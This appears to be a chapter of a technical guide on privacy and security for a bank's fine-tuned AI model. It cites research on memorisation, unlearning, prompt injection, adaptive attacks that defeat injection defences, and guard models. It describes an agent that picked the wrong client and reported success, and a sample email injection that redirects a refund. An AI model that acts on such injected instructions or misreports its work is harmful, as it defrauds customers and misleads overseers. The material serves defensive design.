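Repeating personal details in fine-tuning data can make them much easier to extract. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Each detail appeared between 1 and 50 times. When prompted with the text preceding each detail, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16.4% of those that appeared five times, 64.4% of those that appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 3 1B reproduced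 almost none at ten repetitions but 61.7% at 50. Removing duplicate messages is therefore a simple precaution, although it won't catch a phone number repeated in different messages.

Membership scores were poor at predicting which details the models would reproduce (the best had an AUC of 0.69 and another had 0.54), so a bank also needs to run extraction tests.

Noor and colleagues trained their models to output personal details, but in many applications such details appear only in the input and are irrelevant to the task. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, from which models learned to write follow-up plans. Repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in how often Llama 3.2 1B produced a patient's name. Names in document headers were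 among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times higher.

A model can complete a name correctly by guessing, so an extraction test needs the model from before fine-tuning as a baseline. The original Llama model completed 25 names correctly from the preceding text and the first letter of the name, without having seen the hospital's records. After fine-tuning, it completed 46 on average.

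Someone who already knows a little about a customer may be able to extract more from a model fine-tuned on that customer's data. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, fine-tuned models on small sets of medical and legal conversations containing invented personal data, then tried to recover named people's email addresses, cities and dates of birth. Even limited background knowledge, such as a person's symptoms, could make this much easier. Their method needs the model's token probabilities, which there is no reason to show to an application's users.

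### Leaks during ordinary use

Models can also leak personal data when nobody is trying to extract it. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh fine-tuned chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real booking-support message pairs, with and without the personal data. On the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, the average rate of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits. The damage was worst when the messages contained personal data, and those models also leaked some of it in harmful answers at double-digit rates. They also put customers' identifiers into answers to philosophical questions.

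Swapping the speakers' roles in the training data reduced the leaks but did not reliably restore refusals. Choudhari and Singh conclude that removing personal data is a safety measure as well as a legal duty. Removal protects only partially, because fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals even when that data contains nothing personal.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's judgement about what to share and with whom. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found this damage in models trained on harmless material, such as emotional-support conversations and debugging code that prints internal variables. The models still scored well on standard safety and ability tests. A bank therefore needs its own privacy tests, such as one where the prompt contains a customer's record and her brother asks why she missed a payment.

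### Minimisation and redaction

Minimisation means leaving out data that the task doesn't need. A training example about handling a missed payment has to include the missed payment, but not Ana's name, phone number or hospital stay. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, lists practical steps in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026). It suggests considering synthetic data first, setting precise criteria for collection and filtering out whole categories of data. The guidelines don't cover an organisation's own records, but the same steps would work there.

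Redaction replaces personal details with placeholders. OpenAI's Privacy Filter does this with a model small enough to run on a laptop, so the text need not leave the bank. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter found 98.0% of the personal data in a large synthetic benchmark. On a dataset of medical consultations and legal questions, which was less like its training data, it found 79.5%. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the dataset's training examples raised this to 96.0%.

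Suppose the bank has 10,000 conversations with three personal details in each. If these rates are the chance of finding each detail, the filter would miss 600 details at the benchmark rate, 6,150 at the lower rate and 1,200 after fine-tuning. The bank therefore has to test the filter on its own conversations.

The filter found 91.9% of phone numbers when words such as "my home landline number" came just before them, but only 31.8% when there was no such clue. It found 93.1% of personal data in Portuguese text and 80.1% in Hausa. It may also miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions. A filter that misses an unusual name once will probably miss it again in the same customer's other messages, which gives the model more chances to memorise it.

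Removing every name and number may still leave someone identifiable. For example, if a message mentions that its writer is the only dentist in a village and had heart surgery in May, a reader could work out who wrote it. De Bourcy and colleagues therefore warn against treating the filter as a guarantee of anonymity.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the result. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example and any set *S* of possible results,

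$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Let *S* be all the models that would reveal Ana's phone number. Suppose that training without her message produces such a model with probability one in a million. With ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, adding her message can raise the probability to at most 148 × 0.000001 + 0.00001, or about 1 in 6,300. A larger ε gives weaker protection, and with ε = 8 the limit rises to about 1 in 330.

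Developers usually achieve this by changing how the model learns from each batch of *B* examples:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Here *g*ᵢ is the gradient of example *i*. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than *C* to length *C*. With *C* = 1, a gradient of length 8 shrinks to 1, while one of length 0.5 stays the same. The second term adds random noise in proportion to *C*, the most that any one example can contribute. A larger σ adds more noise and gives a smaller ε.

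Noor and colleagues tested clipping with and without noise. Clipping alone barely reduced accuracy but gave unreliable protection. It cut Llama's extraction rate at ten repetitions from 64.4% to nearly zero, yet at 50 repetitions the model reproduced every detail. In Gemma 3, clipping raised the rate at 50 repetitions from 61.7% to 83.3%.

With noise added and ε = 5, none of the 9,600 extraction attempts succeeded, but accuracy fell. The table shows the results for sorting news articles into four topics and for judging how two sentences relate logically, a task with three possible answers.

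| Model | News, ordinary training | News, private training | Logic, ordinary training | Logic, private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

VaultGemma's developers pretrained it with differential privacy, but that protects only the pretraining data. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model reproduced 45.8% of the details it had seen 50 times. After private training, it did no better than guessing on the logic task.

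The guarantee usually covers one training example rather than one person. If Ana's number appears in ten examples, the effective ε can be ten times larger, and at ε = 50 the formula no longer sets a useful limit. Noor and colleagues found that their models resisted extraction even at 50 repetitions, but they observed this only for the attacks they tried, and the formal guarantee did not ensure it.

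Stronger attacks can find leaks that weaker ones miss. At ε = 8, Marek and colleagues' strongest membership test had an average AUC of 0.78 on fine-tuning data that resembled the pretraining data, and 0.73 on data that did not. A weaker test scored 0.55 and 0.51 respectively, which would have made the models look almost perfectly private. Private fine-tuning also does not protect data in the original model, the retrieval index, the prompt or the logs.

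### Limiting retrieval to what the user may see

A retrieval system can protect records by searching only the documents the user has permission to read. For Ana, these are the bank's public documents and her own records. The application should take her identity from the login, not the conversation, or anyone could type her name and get her records. Restricting the search also limits what an attacker can steal by planting instructions in a document.

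Some answers reach more than one person. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) argues that everyone involved in an interaction must have permission to see all the content used in it. If an adviser uses the assistant to draft a reply to Ana's brother, the search should leave out Ana's record, even though the adviser is allowed to read it.

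Access checks should follow fixed rules. *ARBITER* (2025) instead uses a language model to enforce role-based access, and reached 85% accuracy on synthetic data. At that rate, 150 of every 1,000 access decisions would be wrong. Fixed rules avoid these errors, but they will still expose a document if someone has set the wrong permissions. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also covers encrypted search and added noise, and notes that protective controls commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality.

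Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft apply the same principle to fine-tuning. Only people with permission to read every document in the training data should have access to the resulting model, so adding documents tends to reduce the number of permitted users. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning product uses a version of this approach. Under this rule, a bank could not train an assistant for customers on any identifiable customer records, because no customer may read another's record. The bank could still train it on invented conversations.

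### Redacting answers and logs

A redaction filter can also check the assistant's answers, but one that only recognises phone numbers can't distinguish a customer's own number, which she may need to confirm, from someone else's. Bhatt and colleagues similarly object that tools that scan outputs for sensitive data can't determine whether an answer comes from material the user isn't allowed to see. A bank could compare the personal details in each answer with the logged-in customer's record and block any that don't match. This would catch another customer's phone number but not a remark about someone's hospital stay.

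The format matters too. OpenAI's filter found only 67.4% of personal data when digits appeared as words, so the bank should test such variations.

Logs need the same care, since they can contain the customer's message, the retrieved documents and the answer. The bank can redact them before storage, restrict who may read them and delete them after a fixed period. Otherwise, details that developers removed from one fine-tuning set may return in the next if it includes these logs.

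### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training that makes a trained model less likely to produce specific information. Szep and colleagues tested UnDial, which lowers the model's scores for the tokens it should forget, then trains the model to match the lowered scores. They also tried preference training, with masked text as the preferred answer and the original text as the rejected one.

The table compares these methods with differential privacy on the hospital summaries. The task score measures how closely a follow-up plan matches the real one. "Names" counts how often a model completed a patient's name from the preceding text and first letter. The fine-tuned 1B results are averages over several runs, and the 8B results come from single runs.

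| Training | Llama 1B task score | Llama 1B names | Llama 8B task score | Llama 8B names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.3 | 25 | 39.9 | 83 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.9 | 46 | 73.9 | 48 |
| Differential privacy | 70.1 | 27 | 71.5 | 50 |
| Unlearning | 70.0 | 29 | 63.5 | 51 |
| Preference training | 72.1 | 31 | 70.1 | 3 |

In the small model, all three methods brought the count close to what the original model got by guessing. In the larger one, only preference training helped. The resulting model produced far fewer names than a model that had never seen the records, so it had probably learned to withhold names in general. Withholding names is useful, but it doesn't show that they were removed from the weights.

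The loss in performance varied with the task. On synthetic financial documents, differential privacy lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 74.8% but barely reduced the number of names extracted. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 76.2% and reduced that number by about a quarter.

Szep and colleagues tested the models on names other than those they had tried to remove. Their results therefore show whether unlearning makes a model less likely to reveal personal data in general, not whether it can remove a particular person's data.

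Information that a model has stopped producing can also return. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, taught small models which email addresses belonged to which people, then continued training them on unrelated text until they gave fewer of the addresses. Later fine-tuning raised recovery by 6 to 21 percentage points, although the attacker supplied none of the true addresses. The same fine-tuning did not increase recovery from a model that had never seen them. Recovery was much weaker after explicit unlearning and when people and addresses were paired at random, which left no pattern for a model to use. A bank should therefore repeat its extraction tests after every round of fine-tuning.

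### When a customer asks for erasure

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, Ana can ask the bank to erase her data. The right has exceptions, and the bank may legally have to keep her transaction records for some years. But that duty would not normally justify keeping her conversation in a training set.

How the bank erases Ana's details depends on whether they are in the retrieval index or in the model's weights. To erase her note from the index, the bank deletes the passage, its encoded version and any stored copies, so later searches cannot return it.

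Deleting the training file leaves the weights unchanged. The bank can't cut her message out of them, because it isn't stored in a separate place and every later training step built on its effects. The sure way to remove her influence is to retrain from a version of the model that never saw her message. This is much easier if the bank used LoRA, because it can delete the adapter and train a new one on the original model, whose weights LoRA left unchanged. The bank also needs a record of which conversations went into which adapter.

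Blocking Ana's number in the assistant's answers is quicker, but the number may remain in the weights, and the bank would have to keep a copy to recognise it. Unlearning also needs a copy of the data to be removed.

### The position of data protection authorities

Whether the right to erasure applies to a model's weights depends largely on whether they count as personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) addresses a question from Ireland's data protection authority about when an AI model can count as anonymous. According to Techzine's *EU declares when an LLM may use personal data*, using a model developed with unlawfully processed personal data is likely to be prohibited unless the model is properly anonymised. A bank that trains on customers' messages without a legal basis could therefore lose the use of the model as well as the data.

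Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted on 7 July, data is safely anonymous if nobody can use it to isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person or infer facts about them. If the data fails any of these three criteria, the holder has to examine further whether someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. By this reasoning, a bank could hardly call a model anonymous if ordinary users could get Ana's phone number from it. One unsuccessful extraction test would not prove that the model is anonymous. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the consultation ran until 30 October, so the text may still change.

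The same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. An independent research institute that receives hospital records without identifying details may be able to treat them as anonymous. A contractor that fine-tunes a model on the bank's behalf may not be able to treat its data as anonymous, because the test under the draft is whether the bank can identify people, and the bank can still identify Ana.

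Authorities have also found problems with ordinary deletion. Zero Day Diary's *EDPB says right to erasure is still being undermined* (2026) describes a joint review by 32 authorities, to which 764 organisations responded. Recurring problems included using weak anonymisation instead of deletion and difficulty removing data from backups. A bank with such problems would struggle to find every copy of a conversation it had used for training.

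Ireland's Data Protection Commission considers training models on people's email and direct messages a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR, partly because it affects people who never agreed to use the AI agent connected to those messages. The regulator set out this position on 4 December 2026 in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). Several technology companies whose agents can connect to this data had planned to train on it and have now committed not to.

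Ana's messages to her own bank are a different case, but a banking assistant that could read her email would raise the same concern. The regulator also told the companies not to train on special category data, such as health information, unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Ana's mention of her hospital stay is health information, and a model can learn to handle a missed payment without that detail.

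## Securing an adapted application against manipulated inputs and data

An assistant that can read email raises a security problem as well as a privacy one, because anyone can send an email and the assistant may act on what it reads. Adaptation creates several such risks. If a fine-tuning set includes customers' conversations, a criminal can add to it by using the chat. If a document store holds emails or uploaded files, retrieval puts text written by outsiders into the model's input. Tools let the model change records or move money, so an attacker who manipulates it can cause those actions as well as wrong answers.

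The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) publishes a widely used list of such threats, the Top 10 for LLM Applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is first in the current list, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and data and model poisoning. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect document stores, are ninth.

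The ranking is based mainly on expert judgement. According to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, practitioners' votes counted for about 75% and 7,714 recorded incidents for the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* explains that prompt injection would not have made the list on incidents alone. OWASP believes companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible, but the incident count would also be low if practitioners were overestimating the threat.

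### An instruction hidden in an email

Suppose an employee asks the bank's assistant to read the morning's customer emails and handle any refunds. In one email, a customer complains that the bank charged an overdraft fee twice. The email also contains an instruction for the assistant to pay the refund into a different account and attach the customer's recent transactions. The employee meant the email as data to assess. If the assistant follows the instruction, it has treated data as a command, which is prompt injection. OWASP defines prompt injection more broadly, to include a user's own message if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

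In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to prevent. He compares it with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the text, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no such separation, because the system prompt, an employee's request and an email reach it as a single text. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

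Domain training does not change this, since the email still arrives in the same text as the instructions. It could even make the problem worse, because good examples of handling customers' emails often show the assistant doing what the email asks. Whether the assistant should comply depends on who wrote the email, which it cannot verify from the text alone.

Developers can also train a model to resist injection, though this can make it less useful. *SecOPD* (2026), which presents one such method, examines 46 mathematics problems that the original model solved and the defended model got wrong. In 20 of them, the defended model's final answer switched to an unrelated problem. Another 12 answers were correct, but the scoring software misread them or rejected their format. Only four contained a reasoning error.

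### Checking training data and adapters

Tampered training data, unlike a malicious email, affects the model's weights before a customer writes in. OWASP calls this data and model poisoning. It lists supply chain risks separately, including those from components a company obtains from others, such as a base model or a LoRA adapter. A tampered model may pass ordinary tests and misbehave only on inputs the attacker chose, so besides testing the model, the bank needs to control the data and components that go into it.

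A provenance check establishes where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. For each fine-tuning set, the bank can record the source of every example, who approved the set, and a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, so the bank can compute it again just before training and stop if it does not match the recorded one. It can check a downloaded adapter the same way against the fingerprint its publisher provides.

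*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends verifying that third-party components come from trusted sources and keeping a registry of them. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, released the guidance in May with the Australian directorate and four other agencies (CISA, 2026).

A matching fingerprint shows only that the file is the one the bank approved. If someone poisoned the file before the bank approved it, it will still pass the check. Conversations from a public chat are especially difficult to screen, since their content can be malicious even when their source is recorded accurately. The bank can limit how many examples come from any one account, have staff review a sample, and keep the previous adapter so that it can switch back.

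### Trust labels on retrieved text

The application can attach a trust label to each retrieved passage, based on who could have written it. The bank's fee table might be labeled "approved by the bank" and the complaint "outside email". The system that stores the passage has to supply the label, because an attacker could write any label into the text itself.

The application can use the label to mark the email as data in the prompt. David C cites work at Microsoft which found that such marking makes injection harder, but a model can still follow an instruction inside the marked text. Ordinary software can also read the label and withhold the refund tool while the email is in the model's input, which limits the damage if the email manipulates the assistant.

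A label has to stay with the information as the application processes it. If the assistant summarises the email, the summary still contains an outsider's claims, even though the bank's own model wrote it. If the application labelled the summary as internal, the attacker could get around the restriction.

### Tests in which the attacker adapts

Many published results for injection defences come from fixed collections of attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes one of these, AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases in areas such as email, banking and travel booking. A defence can do well on a fixed collection by recognising its wording, but a real attacker can change the wording after an attempt fails.

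Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, built a test in which a language model revises injection attacks, using only information about which earlier ones succeeded. They tried ten defences with five models and found that tests with fixed attacks often greatly overstated the protection. PIGuard, a classifier designed to detect injections, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model, but the revised attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Ma and colleagues also cite work by Nasr and colleagues, in which attackers who could see the model's weights and knew how each defence worked raised attack success above 90% for many published defences.

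Some defences resisted attacks better, especially those that restrict what the assistant can do instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Five of the ten defences had kept the success rate of the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini close to zero. The revised attacks succeeded more often against all of these except Progent, which applies written rules about which tools an agent may call and when. However, most of the ten either remained insecure or made the agent considerably less useful. Restricting actions also requires a clear idea of what the user wants done, which many requests do not provide.

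In Ma and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded much more often when the user made a vague request that let the text determine the action, such as "deal with this email", than when the user named the action. The employee in the example would be safer asking for a list of refund requests and then choosing which ones to process.

An assistant can score highly on user tasks during an attack and still be insecure. AgentDojo scores the user's task and the attacker's task separately, so an assistant that refunds the right customer but also sends her transactions to a criminal is counted as completing both. A bank needs both figures, as well as how many tasks the assistant completes when nobody is attacking it.

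### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its work requires. An assistant that explains fees needs to read the fee table but does not need a tool for transferring money. OWASP calls the opposite mistake excessive agency and attributes it to unnecessary functions and permissions, and too much freedom to act without approval. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list.

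In security, a "confused deputy" is a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its access. David C regards language models as inherently confusable and recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a bank's assistant reading a complaint emailed by a stranger should not be able to issue refunds, because the stranger cannot issue them. It could still summarise the complaint and open a case for an employee.

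Suppose criminals send 1,000 malicious emails, 30 of them fool the assistant, and each of those can make it transfer up to 5,000 pounds. The bank could lose up to 150,000 pounds. A better filter that halves the successes would reduce that to 75,000 pounds. If the assistant could only refund an 8-pound fee to the account that paid it, 30 successes would cost the bank at most 240 pounds, and the criminals would gain nothing unless they owned the accounts.

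The application also has to check permissions each time the assistant acts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer-support agent that checks permissions only at start-up and then relies on the saved result. An attacker who compromises the agent's scheduling component can use sensitive account functions, then reach other agents that handle billing and refunds. Separating those agents would contain the attack.

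The guidance also recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Explaining fees would usually qualify, but making transfers from customers' accounts would not. A bank that automates payments goes against the agencies' advice and needs strong controls on each action.

### A refund under a typed action contract

Suppose Ana Duarte logs in to the bank's app and asks for a refund because the bank charged her the 8-pound overdraft fee twice. A typed action contract turns the refund into a form with fixed fields. The model can fill in the form, but ordinary software decides whether to act on it. The bank's contract might look like this:

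| The model proposes | The software checks | An employee must approve |
|---|---|---|
| The transaction to refund | It is a fee on Ana's account, with no earlier refund | If the fee is more than a year old |
| The amount | It is above zero and no more than the fee | If it exceeds 50 pounds |
| A reason from a fixed list | The records support it, for example by showing two charges | If the reason is goodwill |

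The form has no field for the receiving account. The bank's software always sends the refund to the account that paid the fee, so an instruction hidden in a document cannot redirect the money.

*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) describes a working system that limits what a language model can do in a business application for managing clients. The model sees only the actions that the current user may take. When it proposes one, the software checks the user's permission again, looks for missing fields and applies the same validation rules it would apply to a form completed by a person. If the request is ambiguous, the system asks the user to choose. It holds sensitive actions until a person approves them, then carries them out through the application's existing services. If an error prevents a permission check from completing, the system withholds the action.

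The result of a check can be more than yes or no. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, a proposal from the company SuperAgentX AI, write it as

$$\text{Eval}(q, \Pi) = (d, \Gamma)$$

where *q* is the proposed action and its context, Π is the set of policies, *d* is the decision and Γ is a set of obligations. For a 60-pound refund, the decision might be to allow it, with obligations to get an employee's approval and record the payment.

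Sohail and Haider tested their system on 25 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, running each task once. They compared it with a version that had no permission filtering, validation or approval step.

| | With the controls | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe actions | 0 | 2 |
| Tasks that needed further human action | 8 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Average time per routine action | About 6.0 seconds | About 4.5 seconds |

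Both unsafe actions involved the wrong client. In one type of task, a user asked to change John's phone number when the database contained three clients called John. The controlled system asked which John the user meant, while the other version picked one and reported success. The application's authorisation checks could not catch this mistake, because the user had permission to edit all three clients.

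The controls helped the model finish more tasks partly because their error messages listed the missing fields, so the model could ask the user for them. But a badly written contract can block legitimate work. During the evaluation, one contract lacked some default values and caused five validation failures in a row until the developers corrected it.

The test covered a model's own mistakes and did not include prompt injection. Sohail and Haider cite results for Progent, which also checks proposed actions outside the model. In those results, Progent reduced attack success to zero on several benchmarks without making the agents less useful. Neither approach can determine whether a valid action is what the customer wants. If a manipulated document causes the assistant to propose a refund that Ana never requested, the software will allow it as long as it satisfies every rule. The contract's limits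 then determine how much the bank can lose.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and having a person approve them as well when the stakes are high. Several agents provide less protection if they all read the same malicious email, since it may fool more than one of them. An employee can be misled too, so the approval screen should show the transaction and amount from the bank's records instead of the assistant's summary.

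Rejected proposals can give early warning of an attack. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, which may produce a series of failed tool calls. The bank should record these failures and investigate unusual patterns. The joint guidance recommends keeping agents from writing to the logs.

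## Filters and checks outside the model

Ordinary software can check the fields in a refund form, but most of what a bank's assistant reads and writes is free text. Developers often check this text with a guard model, which the bank can add or replace without retraining its assistant.

### From verdict to action

Suppose a customer writes, "Your fraud team told me to move my savings. How do I raise my transfer limit?" The application sends this message and a policy to the guard. The policy might include a rule about customers under pressure to make a payment. The guard returns either a label such as "unsafe", often with a category, or a score between 0 and 1.

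Many guards are language models that generate a "safe" or "unsafe" label as text, so developers can use the probability of the "unsafe" token as a score. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) caution in *Poly-Guard* that there is no clear evidence that these probabilities are calibrated, so a score of 0.8 may not mean an 80% chance of harm. Some commercial guards return only a verdict, without a score.

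The application flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold, and ordinary software then decides what to do with it. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system that separates detection from action. Several small detectors examine the text at the same time, and a policy manager combines their findings and passes, masks or blocks the text. The policy manager can allow a person's name or mildly rude language, but block a sentence that combines a name with any hateful language. The bank could also apply different rules in different countries without retraining a detector.

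The customer above is probably the victim of a scam, so blocking would be a poor response. The application could show her a warning or pass the conversation to the real fraud team. It could also warn the main model. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) blocks clearly harmful requests and puts a short risk report in front of the others before the main model processes them. The application could also rewrite an answer, for example by replacing a recommendation with general information, and then check the new version.

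### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones. The table uses invented figures for a bank that receives 10,000 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones.

| Threshold | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 50 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 300 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 800 | 11% |

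Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard catches, which is 85% at a threshold of 0.5. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 22% at the same threshold. Researchers often combine them in the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F1 scores in the table are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.19 from top to bottom, but the threshold with the highest score misses 40 harmful messages. The bank should instead compare the consequences of each kind of error. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 creates 785 more flags and catches 35 more harmful messages. That may be worthwhile if a flag only triggers a short warning, but not if it freezes an account.

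A detector's precision also depends on how common harmful content is. OneShield's self-harm detector had a precision of 96.0% on a test set with many examples of self-harm. When DeLuca and colleagues used it to screen public contributions to an open-source project, where such content was rare, its precision was between 29.6% and 37.5%, even though it flagged at most 0.32% of the harmless text. It caught every known case, but the percentages are consistent with very small counts, such as three real cases among eight flags.

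### Fixed categories and custom policies

Fixed-category guards, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, classify text using a list of harms chosen in training. They are ready to use but can miss violations of an organisation's own rules. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested guards on DynaBench, a set of conversations with custom rules. Qwen3Guard 8B, a fixed-category guard, caught 2.3% of the violations, while DynaGuard 8B, which takes the rules as input, caught 68.9%. Every flag from Qwen3Guard was correct, so measuring precision alone would not have revealed the violations it missed.

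DynaBench is a somewhat unfair test of a harm classifier, because some of its rules concern matters such as emojis. But general guards also miss serious problems in specialised fields. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that open-source guards missed most of the financial content risks in a set of deliberately difficult requests (*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*).

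A policy-reading guard takes the organisation's written rules as input each time it checks a text, so the organisation can change a rule by editing its wording. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) evaluates two open-weight guards of this kind, which output their reasoning as well as a label. In a test that applied several policies at once, the larger guard labelled 46.3% of texts correctly under every policy, compared with 43.2% for the general model GPT-5 Thinking.

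OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform a guard that reads a written policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends policy-reading guards for nuanced subjects, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for uses where an explanation matters more than speed. A bank with a new rule could start with a policy-reading guard and train a classifier once it has collected enough cases.

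Rules that depend on each other are much harder for these guards. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations at three levels of difficulty. The first had separate rules, the second added exceptions and conditions, and the third expressed similar rules through invented concepts. The table shows how often a model identified the exact set of broken rules, which was usually about six of the 16 to 33 rules.

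| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores understate how useful the guards would be for blocking, since finding one violation may be enough to stop an answer. However, an audit log or a tailored reply requires identifying the correct rule. Checking one rule at a time helped the smaller guard greatly, but at the second level it takes about 29 checks per conversation. The researchers had also already grouped the relevant parts of the policy. A common error, even in GPT-5.5, was treating a claim as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it.

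Guard models also tend to fall back on what they learned in training. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that when a policy forbade content that is normally safe, an 8-billion-parameter general model was 38% accurate and the best version of SingGuard was 57% accurate. When the policy still permitted such content, their accuracy was 94% and 92%, respectively. A bank's rule against naming competitors is an example of a policy that forbids normally safe content.

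*LPG* (2026) describes a useful test for the opposite mistake. The test takes unsafe examples, removes every rule they break from the policy, and changes the correct answer to "safe". A guard that still flags these examples is not following the policy it received.

### Rules in code and activation probes

Ordinary code suits rules that developers can state exactly. It can block any answer that contains a name from a list of rival banks, or require an interest rate in any answer that mentions a loan. It needs no training data, runs almost instantly and gives the same result every time. But a list of names won't catch an answer that describes a rival without naming it, such as "the bank with the orange logo".

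Activation probes, like the topic gates that Delcourt and colleagues trained, are small classifiers that take the main model's internal activations as input. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, built one for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran labelled prompts through the model, recorded the 4,096 activations in the final layer at the last token, and trained a network with 12.6 million parameters on them to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

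The probe's F1 score on the AEGIS 2.0 collection was 83.5%, compared with published scores of 81.9% for WildGuard (7 billion parameters) and 77.3% for Llama Guard 3 (8 billion). On BeaverTails, the probe scored 82.7% and WildGuard scored 84.4%. The probe scored 99.1% on a third collection, but the researchers used only the plain requests and left out the jailbreaks.

The probe ran in less than a millisecond, alongside the model's own work. External guards add more time because the application has to wait for them:

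$$L = T_{\text{input}} + T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{output}} + 2T_{\text{network}}$$

The customer waits 2.7 seconds if each check takes 0.3 seconds, the model takes 2 seconds and each network call takes 0.05 seconds. Khatri and colleagues cite delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guards. With an output guard, the application may also have to hold back text that it would otherwise show as the model generates it.

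Probes take little compute to run but are harder to install. As *Undercurrent* (2026) explains, serving software processes many users' requests together, and the rows of activations that belong to each request change at every step, so a mistake could link one customer's activations to another's message. Developers also have to decide whether the answer waits for the probe, and whether it goes ahead if the probe times out. *GateWatch* (2026) points out that an organisation may need many probes at once and may have to explain their decisions, which is difficult with ordinary probes. Fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so the bank would also have to retest every probe after each round of training.

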